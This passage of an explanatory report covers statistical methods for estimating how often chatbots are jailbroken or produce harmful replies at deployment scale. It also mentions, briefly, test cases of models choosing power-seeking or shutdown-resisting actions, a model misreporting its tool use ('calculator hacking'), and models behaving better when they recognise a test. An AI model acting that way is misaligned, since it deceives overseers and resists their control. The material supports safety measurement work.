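The tester could instead divide the 90 confirmed breaches by the judge's true positive rate (TPR) to estimate the total, including the breaches the judge missed. But measuring the TPR requires known breaches, which are scarce when failures are rare. If the judge caught nine of ten known breaches, the Wilson interval for its TPR would run from about 60% to 98%. The estimated total would then range from 92 to 151, and that range would be valid only if the known breaches were similar to the ones in the test.

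If an automated check flags nothing, reviewers who read only flagged conversations will miss every failure. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a chatbot that takes food and drink orders over several turns. Its automated quality check flagged none of 100 conversations, but people who read them all confirmed 23 distinct defects. The correction was no help because, with no flags, its numerator and denominator are both zero. The language model judge had often detected problems in this chatbot's conversations, but the company's software didn't use its scores to decide which conversations failed. Reading even a small random sample of the unflagged conversations would probably have exposed the fault.

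## What does a low failure rate mean across millions of conversations?

A chatbot that withstands 98% of attacks can still fail thousands of times a week if enough people attack it. To estimate how often it fails, we need both the failure rate and the number of attacks, and the number of attacks is usually much harder to find out.

### The expected number of breaches

Let $N$ be the number of conversations in a week, $a$ the adversarial share (the fraction in which the user is trying to get forbidden content) and $p$ the breach rate in those conversations. The expected number of breaches is

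$$N \times a \times p.$$

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, and we treat them all as ChatGPT users here. Suppose there is one adversarial conversation a week for every 10,000 users, which gives 120,000 a week. We chose that rate to keep the arithmetic simple, and the true one could easily be ten times higher or lower. The number of ordinary conversations doesn't affect this total. If users average one conversation a week, $a$ is one in 10,000, and if they average ten, $a$ is one in 100,000 and $N$ is ten times as large.

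The table shows the expected breaches per week for the assumed share and for shares ten times lower and higher. The first three rates come from the McGill audit, and the last is hypothetical.

| Breach rate | 12,000 attacks | 120,000 attacks | 1.2 million attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% (ChatGPT API) | 7,440 | 74,400 | 744,000 |
| 38% (ChatGPT app) | 4,560 | 45,600 | 456,000 |
| 2% (Claude API) | 240 | 2,400 | 24,000 |
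| 0.01% | 1.2 | 12 | 120 |

The guess about the adversarial share affects the number of breaches more than the difference between the best and worst products in the audit does. Going from the worst product's 62% failure rate to the best product's 2% cuts breaches by a factor of 31, while going from the highest guess to the lowest in the three columns cuts them by a factor of 100.

We can also calculate the chance of at least one breach in a week. If breaches are independent, this is the any-of-K rate with $K = Na$ attacks. For small $p$ it is about

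$$1-e^{-Nap}.$$

With 12 expected breaches, the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. With 1.2, it is 70%. To keep it below 5% in a week with 120,000 attacks, the company would need a breach rate below one in 2.3 million.

The breach rate also applies to real use only if the simulated attackers resemble real ones. McGill's attacker simulated a determined user with 20 turns, but many real attackers may put in less effort. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreaks were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations.

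But simple attacks can work nearly as well as elaborate ones. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared the two on Anthropic's models, using 7,826 forbidden goals. On Fable 5, a single persuasive message succeeded on 0.42% of goals and an automated search on 5.02%. On its successor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 7.63% and 8.75%. If real attackers mostly send one persuasive message, using the search rate would overstate Fable 5's breaches twelvefold but barely change the estimate for Fable 5.1. (A different attacker model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the gap between the models.)

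### Multiplying by the wrong number

The breach rate applies only to adversarial conversations, but people often multiply it by all conversations. With 1.2 billion conversations a week, a 2% rate would then give 24 million breaches, 10,000 times the 2,400 in the table. That figure would be correct only if every conversation were a 20-turn attack.

News reports can lead readers to make this mistake by omitting what the percentage measures. Osman (2026), in *Some AI chatbots are much better at blocking harmful content than others*, reports that Gemini and ChatGPT produced harmful content "in response to 62 per cent of requests" in the McGill audit. The 62% is a share of adversarial conversations held through an API, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbots produce harmful content in response to requests in general.

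An example from outside jailbreaking is the AI-written answers at the top of Google's search results. The New York Times had a start-up, Oumi, check 4,326 searches, and 91% of the newer model's answers were accurate. TechSpot reports that with about 5 trillion searches a year, users could see more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. That is a tenth of all searches in an hour, but Google doesn't show an AI answer for every search, and Oumi's questions came from a benchmark. Google objected that the test didn't reflect real use, which is a fair criticism of the 57 million estimate whether or not the 91% is sound.

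Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, are more careful about which conversations they count. They estimate how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users who sought support. They multiply their estimate of weekly users by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. This gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

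They then multiply by the share of responses from ChatGPT's default model that were undesired, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The failure rate is the weak step. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI says it deliberately tested examples likely to draw out bad responses, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". If the model failed in 6% of ordinary conversations on the subject instead of 60%, the 2024 total would be 240,000. OpenAI also counted as a failure any response that fell short of its desired behaviour, which is a broader category than failing to discourage self-harm.

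Mengesha and colleagues mainly want to know the trend, and they argue that a constant bias cancels out when comparing two years. The bias cancels only if failures in real use fell in the same proportion as failures in the tests. They roughly did for the two versions of GPT-5. The failure rate in OpenAI's automated test fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%, and OpenAI estimates that failures in real use fell by 65%.

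The comparison with the older GPT-4o is less certain. A fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but clinicians who rated responses to hard conversations found only 52% fewer undesired responses. With that smaller improvement, total failures would have grown faster than estimated, although the failure rate per conversation would still have fallen. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation is therefore much more reliable than the figure of 4 million.

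Franco makes a similar but vaguer claim that, with millions of interactions a day, the measured rates mean "a steady, reproducible stream of harmful outputs" available to "anyone willing to iterate". There is no estimate of how many people are willing to do so. The tests also left out the filters and monitoring around finished products, which Franco expects would lower the rate.

Counting only adversarial conversations can make the total too low, because chatbots sometimes give harmful replies that nobody tried to get. If this happens in a fraction $q$ of ordinary conversations, the expected total is

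$$N\,[\,a\,p + (1-a)\,q\,].$$

If $q$ were one in a million and users averaged one conversation a week, there would be about 1,200 such replies, far more than the 12 breaches at a rate of 0.01%. An adversarial test can't estimate $q$ because it contains no ordinary conversations. The mistaken figure of 24 million breaches amounts to assuming that $q$ equals $p$.

### How many tests support a claim of one in a million?

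The 2% in the table is rounded from one breach in 60 runs. For the same 120,000 attacks, its Wilson interval gives roughly 350 to 10,600 breaches a week. That range is calculated as if the 60 runs were independent. If repeated runs of a goal had the intraclass correlation of 0.5 that ChatGPT's results suggest, the range would widen to about 130 to 25,000.

Developers need far larger tests to show that a failure rate is very low. By the rule of three, a developer would have to run about three million adversarial conversations without a breach to support a claim that at most one in a million ends in one. The McGill audit cost about ten cents in outside fees per valid run, so three million runs would cost around $300,000 at that rate. A large company could afford this, but not for every release, language and category of harm.

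Many products that meet the claim would still fail such a test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, considers a system whose true failure rate is about half the claimed limit. With a true rate of one in two million, three million tests would produce 1.5 breaches on average, and the chance of none would be 22%. The tester could instead run more tests and allow some breaches, but an 80% chance of confirming the claim at the same confidence level would require about 19 million tests, with up to 12 breaches allowed.

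If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations in three million tests, people would have to check about 30,000 flags. If it also missed 10% of real breaches, the tester would need 3.3 million tests without a confirmed breach instead of three million.

Engineers have long used zero-failure tests for machines and electrical parts, and they have to consider whether the maker adjusted the product to pass. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises the same concern about software that sorts cases into two groups. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a chatbot, all with a true failure rate at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A developer who reports only the passing result would be presenting a chance pass as evidence of safety.

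The three million conversations also have to resemble the attacks the claim is about, with many different scenarios instead of repeats of a few.

### A few weak scenarios and many strong ones

Suppose 10% of scenarios have a 10% chance of a breach on each attempt and the rest never fail. The average breach rate is then 1% per attempt. If an attacker tries every scenario 100 times, nearly all the weak scenarios fail at least once, so about 10% of all scenarios are breached. If every scenario had a 1% chance instead, about 63% would be breached.

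The expected number of breaches is the same in both cases. With 100 scenarios tried 100 times each, it is $10{,}000 \times 1\% = 100$. In the uneven case, all of the breaches come from ten scenarios, with about ten each, while in the uniform case they are spread over about 63 scenarios. So an average rate works for $p$ in $N \times a \times p$, as long as it is weighted by how often real attackers try each scenario. But the average doesn't measure how many kinds of forbidden content attackers can obtain.

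Real results are often this uneven. On Fable 5.1, Franco's two attacks succeeded 8.19% of the time overall, but 45.6% on psychological manipulation and about 1% on cybersecurity. The overall rate greatly understates how often the attacks succeed for someone who wants help with manipulation.

The timing of successes also suggests that some goals are much easier than others. The automated search had up to three rounds to improve its messages, and the first round produced 364 of its 670 successes on Fable 5.1. If every goal had the same small chance of success in each round, the three rounds would have produced almost equal numbers of successes.

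Unevenness also makes it risky to project test results to a huge number of attempts. Feng and colleagues' model assumes that every request has some chance of success, however small. The share still unbreached after $K$ attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to $K^{-s}$, where the test results determine $s$. If a quarter of requests remain unbreached after 1,000 attempts and $s$ is 0.4, the model predicts that only about 4% will remain after 100,000.

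*Depth, Not Breadth* found a pattern that doesn't fit this model well. Many requests never succeeded in 100 attempts, while others succeeded nearly every time. The researchers added a group with no chance of success at all. If that group makes up a share $\pi_0$ of requests, the any-of-$K$ rate becomes

$$(1-\pi_0)\,F(K),$$

where $F(K)$ is the rate among the remaining requests. With $\pi_0$ at 20%, the unbreached share could never fall below 20%, however many people tried. Even this version fitted the results poorly, and 100 failed attempts can't tell a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. Across 120,000 attacks a week, that difference matters.

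Which attack is more dangerous can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request worked less often on the first attempt than messages from a specially trained model. By 15 attempts the random changes had succeeded on more requests, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93%, compared with 75% for the model's messages. A company that ranked attacks by their one-attempt rates might put most of its effort into stopping the attack that is less dangerous over many attempts.

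### People who come back

The 120,000 adversarial conversations could come from 120,000 people or from a much smaller group that keeps trying. If every conversation has an independent 2% chance of a breach, the expected number of breaches is 2,400 either way, but the chance that a given attacker succeeds is very different:

| Attackers | Conversations each | Expected breaches | Attackers who succeed at least once |
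|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 1 | 2,400 | 2,400 (2%) |
| 12,000 | 10 | 2,400 | about 2,200 (18%) |
| 1,200 | 100 | 2,400 | about 1,040 (87%) |

A product can therefore have a low breach rate even though most of its persistent attackers eventually get past its safeguards. The same pattern appears in ordinary use. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations in four countries, rated about one in five health conversations high-risk, but most users in every country had at least one high-risk conversation.

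The table assumes that all attackers are equally skilled, which is unlikely. In Gray Swan's November contest, about a quarter of the participants produced all the breaches. If skilled attackers also come back more often, the breach rate across all conversations will be higher than the rate measured from one attempt per attacker.

Account bans can limit this. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until they succeed or lose their account, and the company closes the account after each failed conversation with probability $d$. The attacker's chance of success, $P$, is the chance of succeeding now plus the chance of failing, keeping the account and succeeding later:

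$$P = p + (1-p)(1-d)P, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}.$$

With $p$ at 2% and no bans, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If the company closes the account after 10% of failed conversations, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to 17%, and at 50% it falls to about 4%. Catching more attackers can therefore make success much less likely even if the model stays the same.

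This assumes that a ban keeps people out. When $d$ is 10%, someone who can open ten accounts in succession has an 84% chance of succeeding on at least one of them. Bans also do less good when they come late. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended the offending accounts, though it is a machine-written incident summary and so weak evidence. A suspension prevents further requests from the account, but the user still has any instructions the chatbot already gave.

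### When many people use the same jailbreak

The formula $1-e^{-Nap}$ assumes that one user's success doesn't make another's more likely, but shared jailbreaks violate that assumption. Davies writes in *State of Jailbreaks* that a universal jailbreak works consistently. Once somebody publishes one, thousands of users may therefore succeed within days.

Suppose a working jailbreak spreads in one week out of 100 on average, and 1% of that week's 120,000 attacks succeed with it. That makes 1,200 breaches in the bad week and none in the other 99, for an average of 12 a week. Independent breaches at a rate of 0.01% per attack would give the same average. But the chance of at least one breach in a given week is 1% instead of nearly 100%, and about 59% of years would have no breaches.

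The general formula for the variance shows how much this matters. If the breach rate itself varies from week to week, the weekly count has a variance of approximately

$$Na\,\bar p + (Na)^2\,\operatorname{Var}(p),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average rate. With a constant rate of 0.01%, only the left-hand term remains and the standard deviation is about 3.5 breaches. In the shared-jailbreak example it is about 119. A company that prepared for 12 breaches a week, give or take seven, would be badly surprised.

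Three million conversations without a failure, all held before a new jailbreak appears, show only that the attacks in the test don't work. They can't rule out weeks when a new jailbreak does appear. For this kind of risk, weeks are a better unit than conversations. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 weeks without a new jailbreak, almost six years, to support a claim that weeks with one are rarer than one in 100. Models change far too often for that. Testers can learn more in less time by searching for new universal jailbreaks instead of waiting for them to appear.

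Shared jailbreaks have one advantage for defenders. When 1,200 people use the same jailbreak, the company has 1,200 chances to notice it, and one fix may stop them all. A single fix would help much less if each person had found a different weakness.

### From breaches to harm

Most breaches may hurt nobody. Some users are curious, some are testing the product, and others get an answer they can't use. If a share $h$ of breaches leads to harm, the expected number of harmful cases is

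$$N \times a \times p \times h,$$

and adversarial tests measure only $p$. With 2,400 breaches a week, there would be 240 harmful cases if $h$ were 10% and about two if it were 0.1%.

We can't work out $h$ by dividing reported cases by estimated failures. In the OECD's database of news reports, Mengesha and colleagues found one documented case of a person being harmed in 2024 and four in 2025, after removing duplicates and general stories about chatbot risks. Dividing four cases by their estimated 4 million failures would give a rate of one in a million. But the 4 million is probably too high, for the reasons above, and the four is almost certainly too low because news databases capture only a fraction of harm. Even in the reported cases, it may be unclear how much the chatbot contributed.

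Deliberate misuse is even harder to count. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't determine a trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't identify themselves and failed attacks go unreported. For voice-clone fraud, they could only compare the harm with a broad population of potential victims, though they would have preferred an estimate of how many people fraudsters had targeted.

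Some breaches also cause far more harm than others. One user can share the chatbot's answer with thousands of people, so a single breach may cause many cases of harm. Twelve breaches that each produced a workable attack plan could do more damage than 74,400 that produced insults. Some harm would have happened even without the chatbot. If a bully gets a chatbot to write a message they would otherwise have written themselves, that counts as a breach, but the victim may be no worse off.

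## Can rare failures be estimated from small tests and records of real use?

Rare failures can be estimated this way, within limits. A test of 900 requests can usually predict, to within a factor of ten, how likely the most dangerous of 90,000 similar requests is to get a forbidden answer. Companies' records can then show how often people make such requests. But the forecasts depend on future requests resembling the tested ones, and attackers who adapt will make different ones. Outsiders also can't check most of the records.

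### How a small test can forecast a rare failure

A model's replies to the same request vary, so a request it refuses today may get a forbidden answer once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a forbidden answer the request's elicitation probability, $p$. An ordinary test records only a pass or a fail, so two refused requests look the same even if one has a $p$ of one in 100 and the other one in a billion.

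Much of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger sample will contain requests with even higher ones. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ reaches. In a test of 1,000 requests, the tenth-highest probability estimates $Q(100)$, and the highest roughly estimates $Q(1{,}000)$. The aim is to predict $Q(100{,}000)$ without sending 100,000 requests.

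Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, makes this possible. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$, and assume that the highest scores behave like those of the Gumbel family. The share of requests that score above $\psi$, written $S(\psi)$, then follows a straight line on a log scale:

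$$\ln S(\psi) = c - k\psi.$$

They fit $c$ and $k$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives the score that one request in $n$ reaches, and converting that score back to a probability gives

$$-\ln Q(n) = e^{-c/k}\, n^{-1/k}.$$

So each time $n$ grows tenfold, the logarithm of $Q$ shrinks by the same factor. In this invented example, it halves:

| One request in | Reaches an elicitation probability of | Source |
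|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A tester who collected one reply to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly see no failures. But according to the forecast, a deployment with 100,000 requests will probably include one that causes a failure about a tenth of the time.

The choice of the Gumbel family rests partly on an analogy with how models' prediction errors shrink during training. This analogy doesn't prove that the choice is correct, so the case for the method depends on how well it works in practice.

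### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate it directly instead of sampling thousands of replies.

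They compared their method with a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
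| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure among up to 500,000 requests, which they drew with repeats from their set of 100,000.

The forecasts are more useful than their average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, suggests. Seventy-two percent of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses must account for most of the average. Many of those misses probably involved probabilities too small to matter, since the average absolute error was under two percentage points. The extreme-value method underestimated the danger in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

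Jones and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to test whether some system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of how many prompts would do this were off by an average of 1.05 powers of ten, compared with 4.10 for the baseline.

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of a jailbreak, because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time. Counting key terms is closer to a real jailbreak test, although a reply can contain the term without being useful.

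### Why adaptive attackers break the forecast

The method assumes that test requests and future requests come from the same source. Jones and colleagues say they studied only attackers who don't adapt, but in a multi-turn attack, the attacker adjusts requests based on what has worked so far. The forecast also assumes a new request each time, but an attacker who finds a request with a 10% chance of success can send it 20 times, for an 88% chance of at least one success. Once someone publishes a new jailbreak, many requests may come from a source that the test never sampled.

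The test also has to be large enough to include the rare requests that are most likely to cause failures. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses a technique that works half the time. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of including none of them, in which case none of the ten highest scores would come from the technique. Among 100,000 real requests, about ten would use it and five would succeed.

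No one has checked the forecasts at the scale of a large chatbot. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of requests takes "only slightly more extrapolation" on their graph. But going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold increase, and their experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase.

Real attackers send many different requests and also retry the same ones. This method predicts the effect of sending many more different requests, while Feng and colleagues' method predicts the effect of retrying the same requests many more times.

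### Measuring probabilities too small to sample

The forecast needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and estimating a chance of one in 10,000 by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the work with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make forbidden replies more common, sample from the altered model and then correct for the change. If $x_i$ is one of $k$ sampled replies and $J(x_i)$ is 1 when the judge calls it harmful, the estimate is

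$$\widehat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,J(x_i).$$

Suppose the original model gives a forbidden reply once in 10,000 tries and the altered one once in ten. Suppose also that the alteration makes every forbidden reply 1,000 times as likely. About 50 of 500 replies from the altered model will be forbidden. Each counts as one thousandth of a failure, so together they count as 0.05 failures, and the estimated rate for the original model is $0.05/500$, or one in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

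On open models, these estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces some kind of forbidden reply that the original produces, because a typical sample will miss it.

The brute-force results also show that testing one reply per request can miss many failures. Angell and colleagues sent five models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely reply, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% had got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Judge errors could account for some of these increases, because the judge had 10,000 chances per request to flag a harmless reply by mistake.

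Wording had a very large effect on elicitation probability. The researchers had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most successful paraphrase raised Phi-4's elicitation probability from about one in a million to 19%. A test with one wording per goal can therefore miss most of the risk from that goal, even when nobody is using a jailbreak.

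Angell and colleagues extended the work of Jones and colleagues by using their own estimates instead of the probability of a fixed sentence. They used 30% of the paraphrases to accurately predict the worst results among the other 70%. This was much easier than forecasting a real deployment, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and a random split would put paraphrases of the same request in both.

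Other researchers have pushed the estimates further, but usually on simpler behaviour:

- Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, did early work on small models. Importance sampling beat a method that extrapolated from the models' internal activity, and both beat ordinary sampling.
- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the altered model to make the rare event more likely. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, but on models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and for events whose true probability they could verify, such as whether certain tokens appear.
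- *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its sampling on inputs that are likely to cause errors. Models that were all more than 99.9% accurate still differed by up to 2.4 times in their estimated failure rates.
- *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a guaranteed lower limit on the chance of a harmful reply to a given prompt. A lower limit can prove that a model is too dangerous, but not that it is safe.

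Importance sampling of this kind needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial chatbots. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and replies. The method might find the most extreme tenth of replies, then search nearby prompts for the most extreme tenth of those, and repeat. Three steps reach behaviour with a probability of $0.1^3$, or one in 1,000.

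Eshra and colleagues tried this on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they estimated how often the models wrote excessively long replies, not forbidden ones. The prompts came from a mathematical procedure for picking tokens. They warn that their probabilities apply to that set of prompts and don't estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

None of these studies covers a conversation in which the user responds to the model. Angell and colleagues suggest adding a simulated user, but the result would then depend on how closely the simulation resembled real attackers.

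### What OpenAI found in sensitive conversations

With records of real use, testers don't have to guess what people will ask. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency, suicidal thoughts or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. These users generally aren't attackers, but the figures illustrate what a company can learn from its traffic. The table also gives the share of acceptable replies in more than 1,000 deliberately hard conversations on each subject, before and after an update to GPT-5.

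| Subject | Users in a week | Messages | Hard cases, before | Hard cases, after | Estimated fall in bad replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% | 80% |

If the 0.15% estimate for conversations about suicide still held at 1.2 billion weekly users, about 1.8 million people would have such conversations each week. OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve. False alarms are a particular problem when the conversations being counted are this rare.

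For long conversations, OpenAI built another set of hard cases and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable. That is higher than the 91% for self-harm in the table, but the two sets contain different conversations, so the difference doesn't mean that the model gets safer as a conversation goes on.

Mental health professionals also reviewed more than 1,800 replies. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. A failure rate of 9% is therefore smaller than the 23% to 29% rate of disagreement between experts, and a slightly different standard could change the failure rate substantially.

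OpenAI reports how much bad replies fell in real use, but not how common they were. Readers can't estimate this from the results on hard cases, which are unrepresentative by design. Suppose 1% of sensitive conversations are hard, and the model fails in 9% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate would then be about 0.19%, nearly 50 times lower than on the hard cases.

The hard cases don't reliably show the size of an improvement either. In the first row of the table, the failure rate on hard cases fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%, while OpenAI estimated a drop of 65% in real use. For emotional reliance, the drop was 94% on hard cases and an estimated 80% in real use. The two figures were close only for self-harm.

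### Predicting failures by replaying real conversations

OpenAI has since built a test from its own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model checks these replies for 20 kinds of failure, including forbidden content and lying about tool use. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies to test the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

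Williams and colleagues also report how GPT-5.4 did on OpenAI's usual hard prompts, which come from real conversations that had previously led models to misbehave. This allows a direct comparison with real use:

| Forbidden content | Failure rate on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
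| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

No single factor converts the failure rate on hard prompts to the rate in real use. The hard-prompt rate is about 60 times the real-use rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violence. For extremism, the hard prompts produced no failures, although some occurred in real use. Part of the difference arises because the real-use rate, in the last column, is a share of replies to all requests, most of which are harmless. That rate also combines successful attacks with bad replies that nobody tried to get, so it can't be used as the breach rate $p$ in the expected-count formula.

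Replaying conversations was much better than hard prompts at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. In the 13 cases where the real rate of forbidden content changed by at least half, replaying got the direction right 12 times and hard prompts seven times. Both methods missed the rise in sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

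For GPT-5.4, the method did no better on average than the simple assumption that each failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model. It also predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and expect to reduce these differences.

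A model is less likely to notice that it is being tested when the test replays real conversations than when the test is artificial. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, but at least 98.9% in every group of traditional tests. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could get a misleadingly low failure rate in an artificial one.

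Replaying conversations, like any random sampling, can miss rare breaches. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, so OpenAI still considers red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) necessary.

Replaying also imitates a multi-turn attack poorly, because the new model writes only one reply. The user's earlier messages were responses to the old model. If the new model would have refused on the second turn, the attacker might have tried something else, and the replay can't show what would have happened next. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating more turns, but they were studying ordinary traffic, in which few users are likely to be attackers.

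### Can outsiders do the same?

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for agreeing to publication. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of the conversations, and 95% of the resulting estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in real use.

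The estimates are accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, which is surprisingly good for such old conversations. But about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so the sample contains little evidence about long attacks. Errors were also far larger for failures involving tools and longer tasks.

Outsiders can run this test on any model, but they can't check its accuracy without private data. Only OpenAI could compare the WildChat estimates with its own traffic, and the result may not hold for other companies' users. The researchers also applied the method to 15 models from four companies. They used an OpenAI model as the judge and acknowledge that this judge might favour OpenAI's models.

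### How common are jailbreak attempts?

Traffic records can, in principle, show the adversarial share of traffic and the mix of forbidden requests, which red-teaming can't. A company could use these figures to replace the guesses in the expected-count formula and to weight its test results by how often attackers make each kind of request. Public records are a poor substitute because of who appears in them and how researchers label the conversations.

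*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* combined 2.2 million conversations from several public sources. It counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if software gave the user's messages a toxicity score above a threshold, and as a successful one if the model's replies also scored above it. This method could miss a polite request for dangerous instructions and count an angry user as an attacker. The researchers read a sample from three of the collections and found that most of the conversations weren't jailbreak attempts.

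The users of public research sites may also differ from ChatGPT's. *JailbreakHunter* (2024), which presents a tool for finding jailbreaks in large chat collections, notes that anonymous public platforms typically attract a higher rate of jailbreak attempts than commercial ones. Applying the public platforms' rate to a commercial chatbot would then overestimate the number of breaches to expect.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a collection of a million conversations from one such platform, includes successful jailbreaks of GPT-4 and Claude. To compare models' safety, the paper uses the top five jailbreak attempts against each of ten models, 50 conversations in all. Like OpenAI's hard cases, this selection is useful for comparing models but can't show how often a typical attempt succeeds.

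Attackers' own records are another source. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's Talos security group studied prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed online. The hackers had used commercial AI models to write malware and look for software vulnerabilities. These records are valuable because nobody staged them for a test, but they come only from hackers who made that mistake, and they can't show what share of all users are attackers.

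Some of the hackers also appeared to be using stolen business accounts and API access. OpenAI's replay study excluded business and API traffic, along with temporary chats and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. Anyone who wants to avoid attention could easily fall into one of those groups, so even a company's own sample may contain too few attackers.

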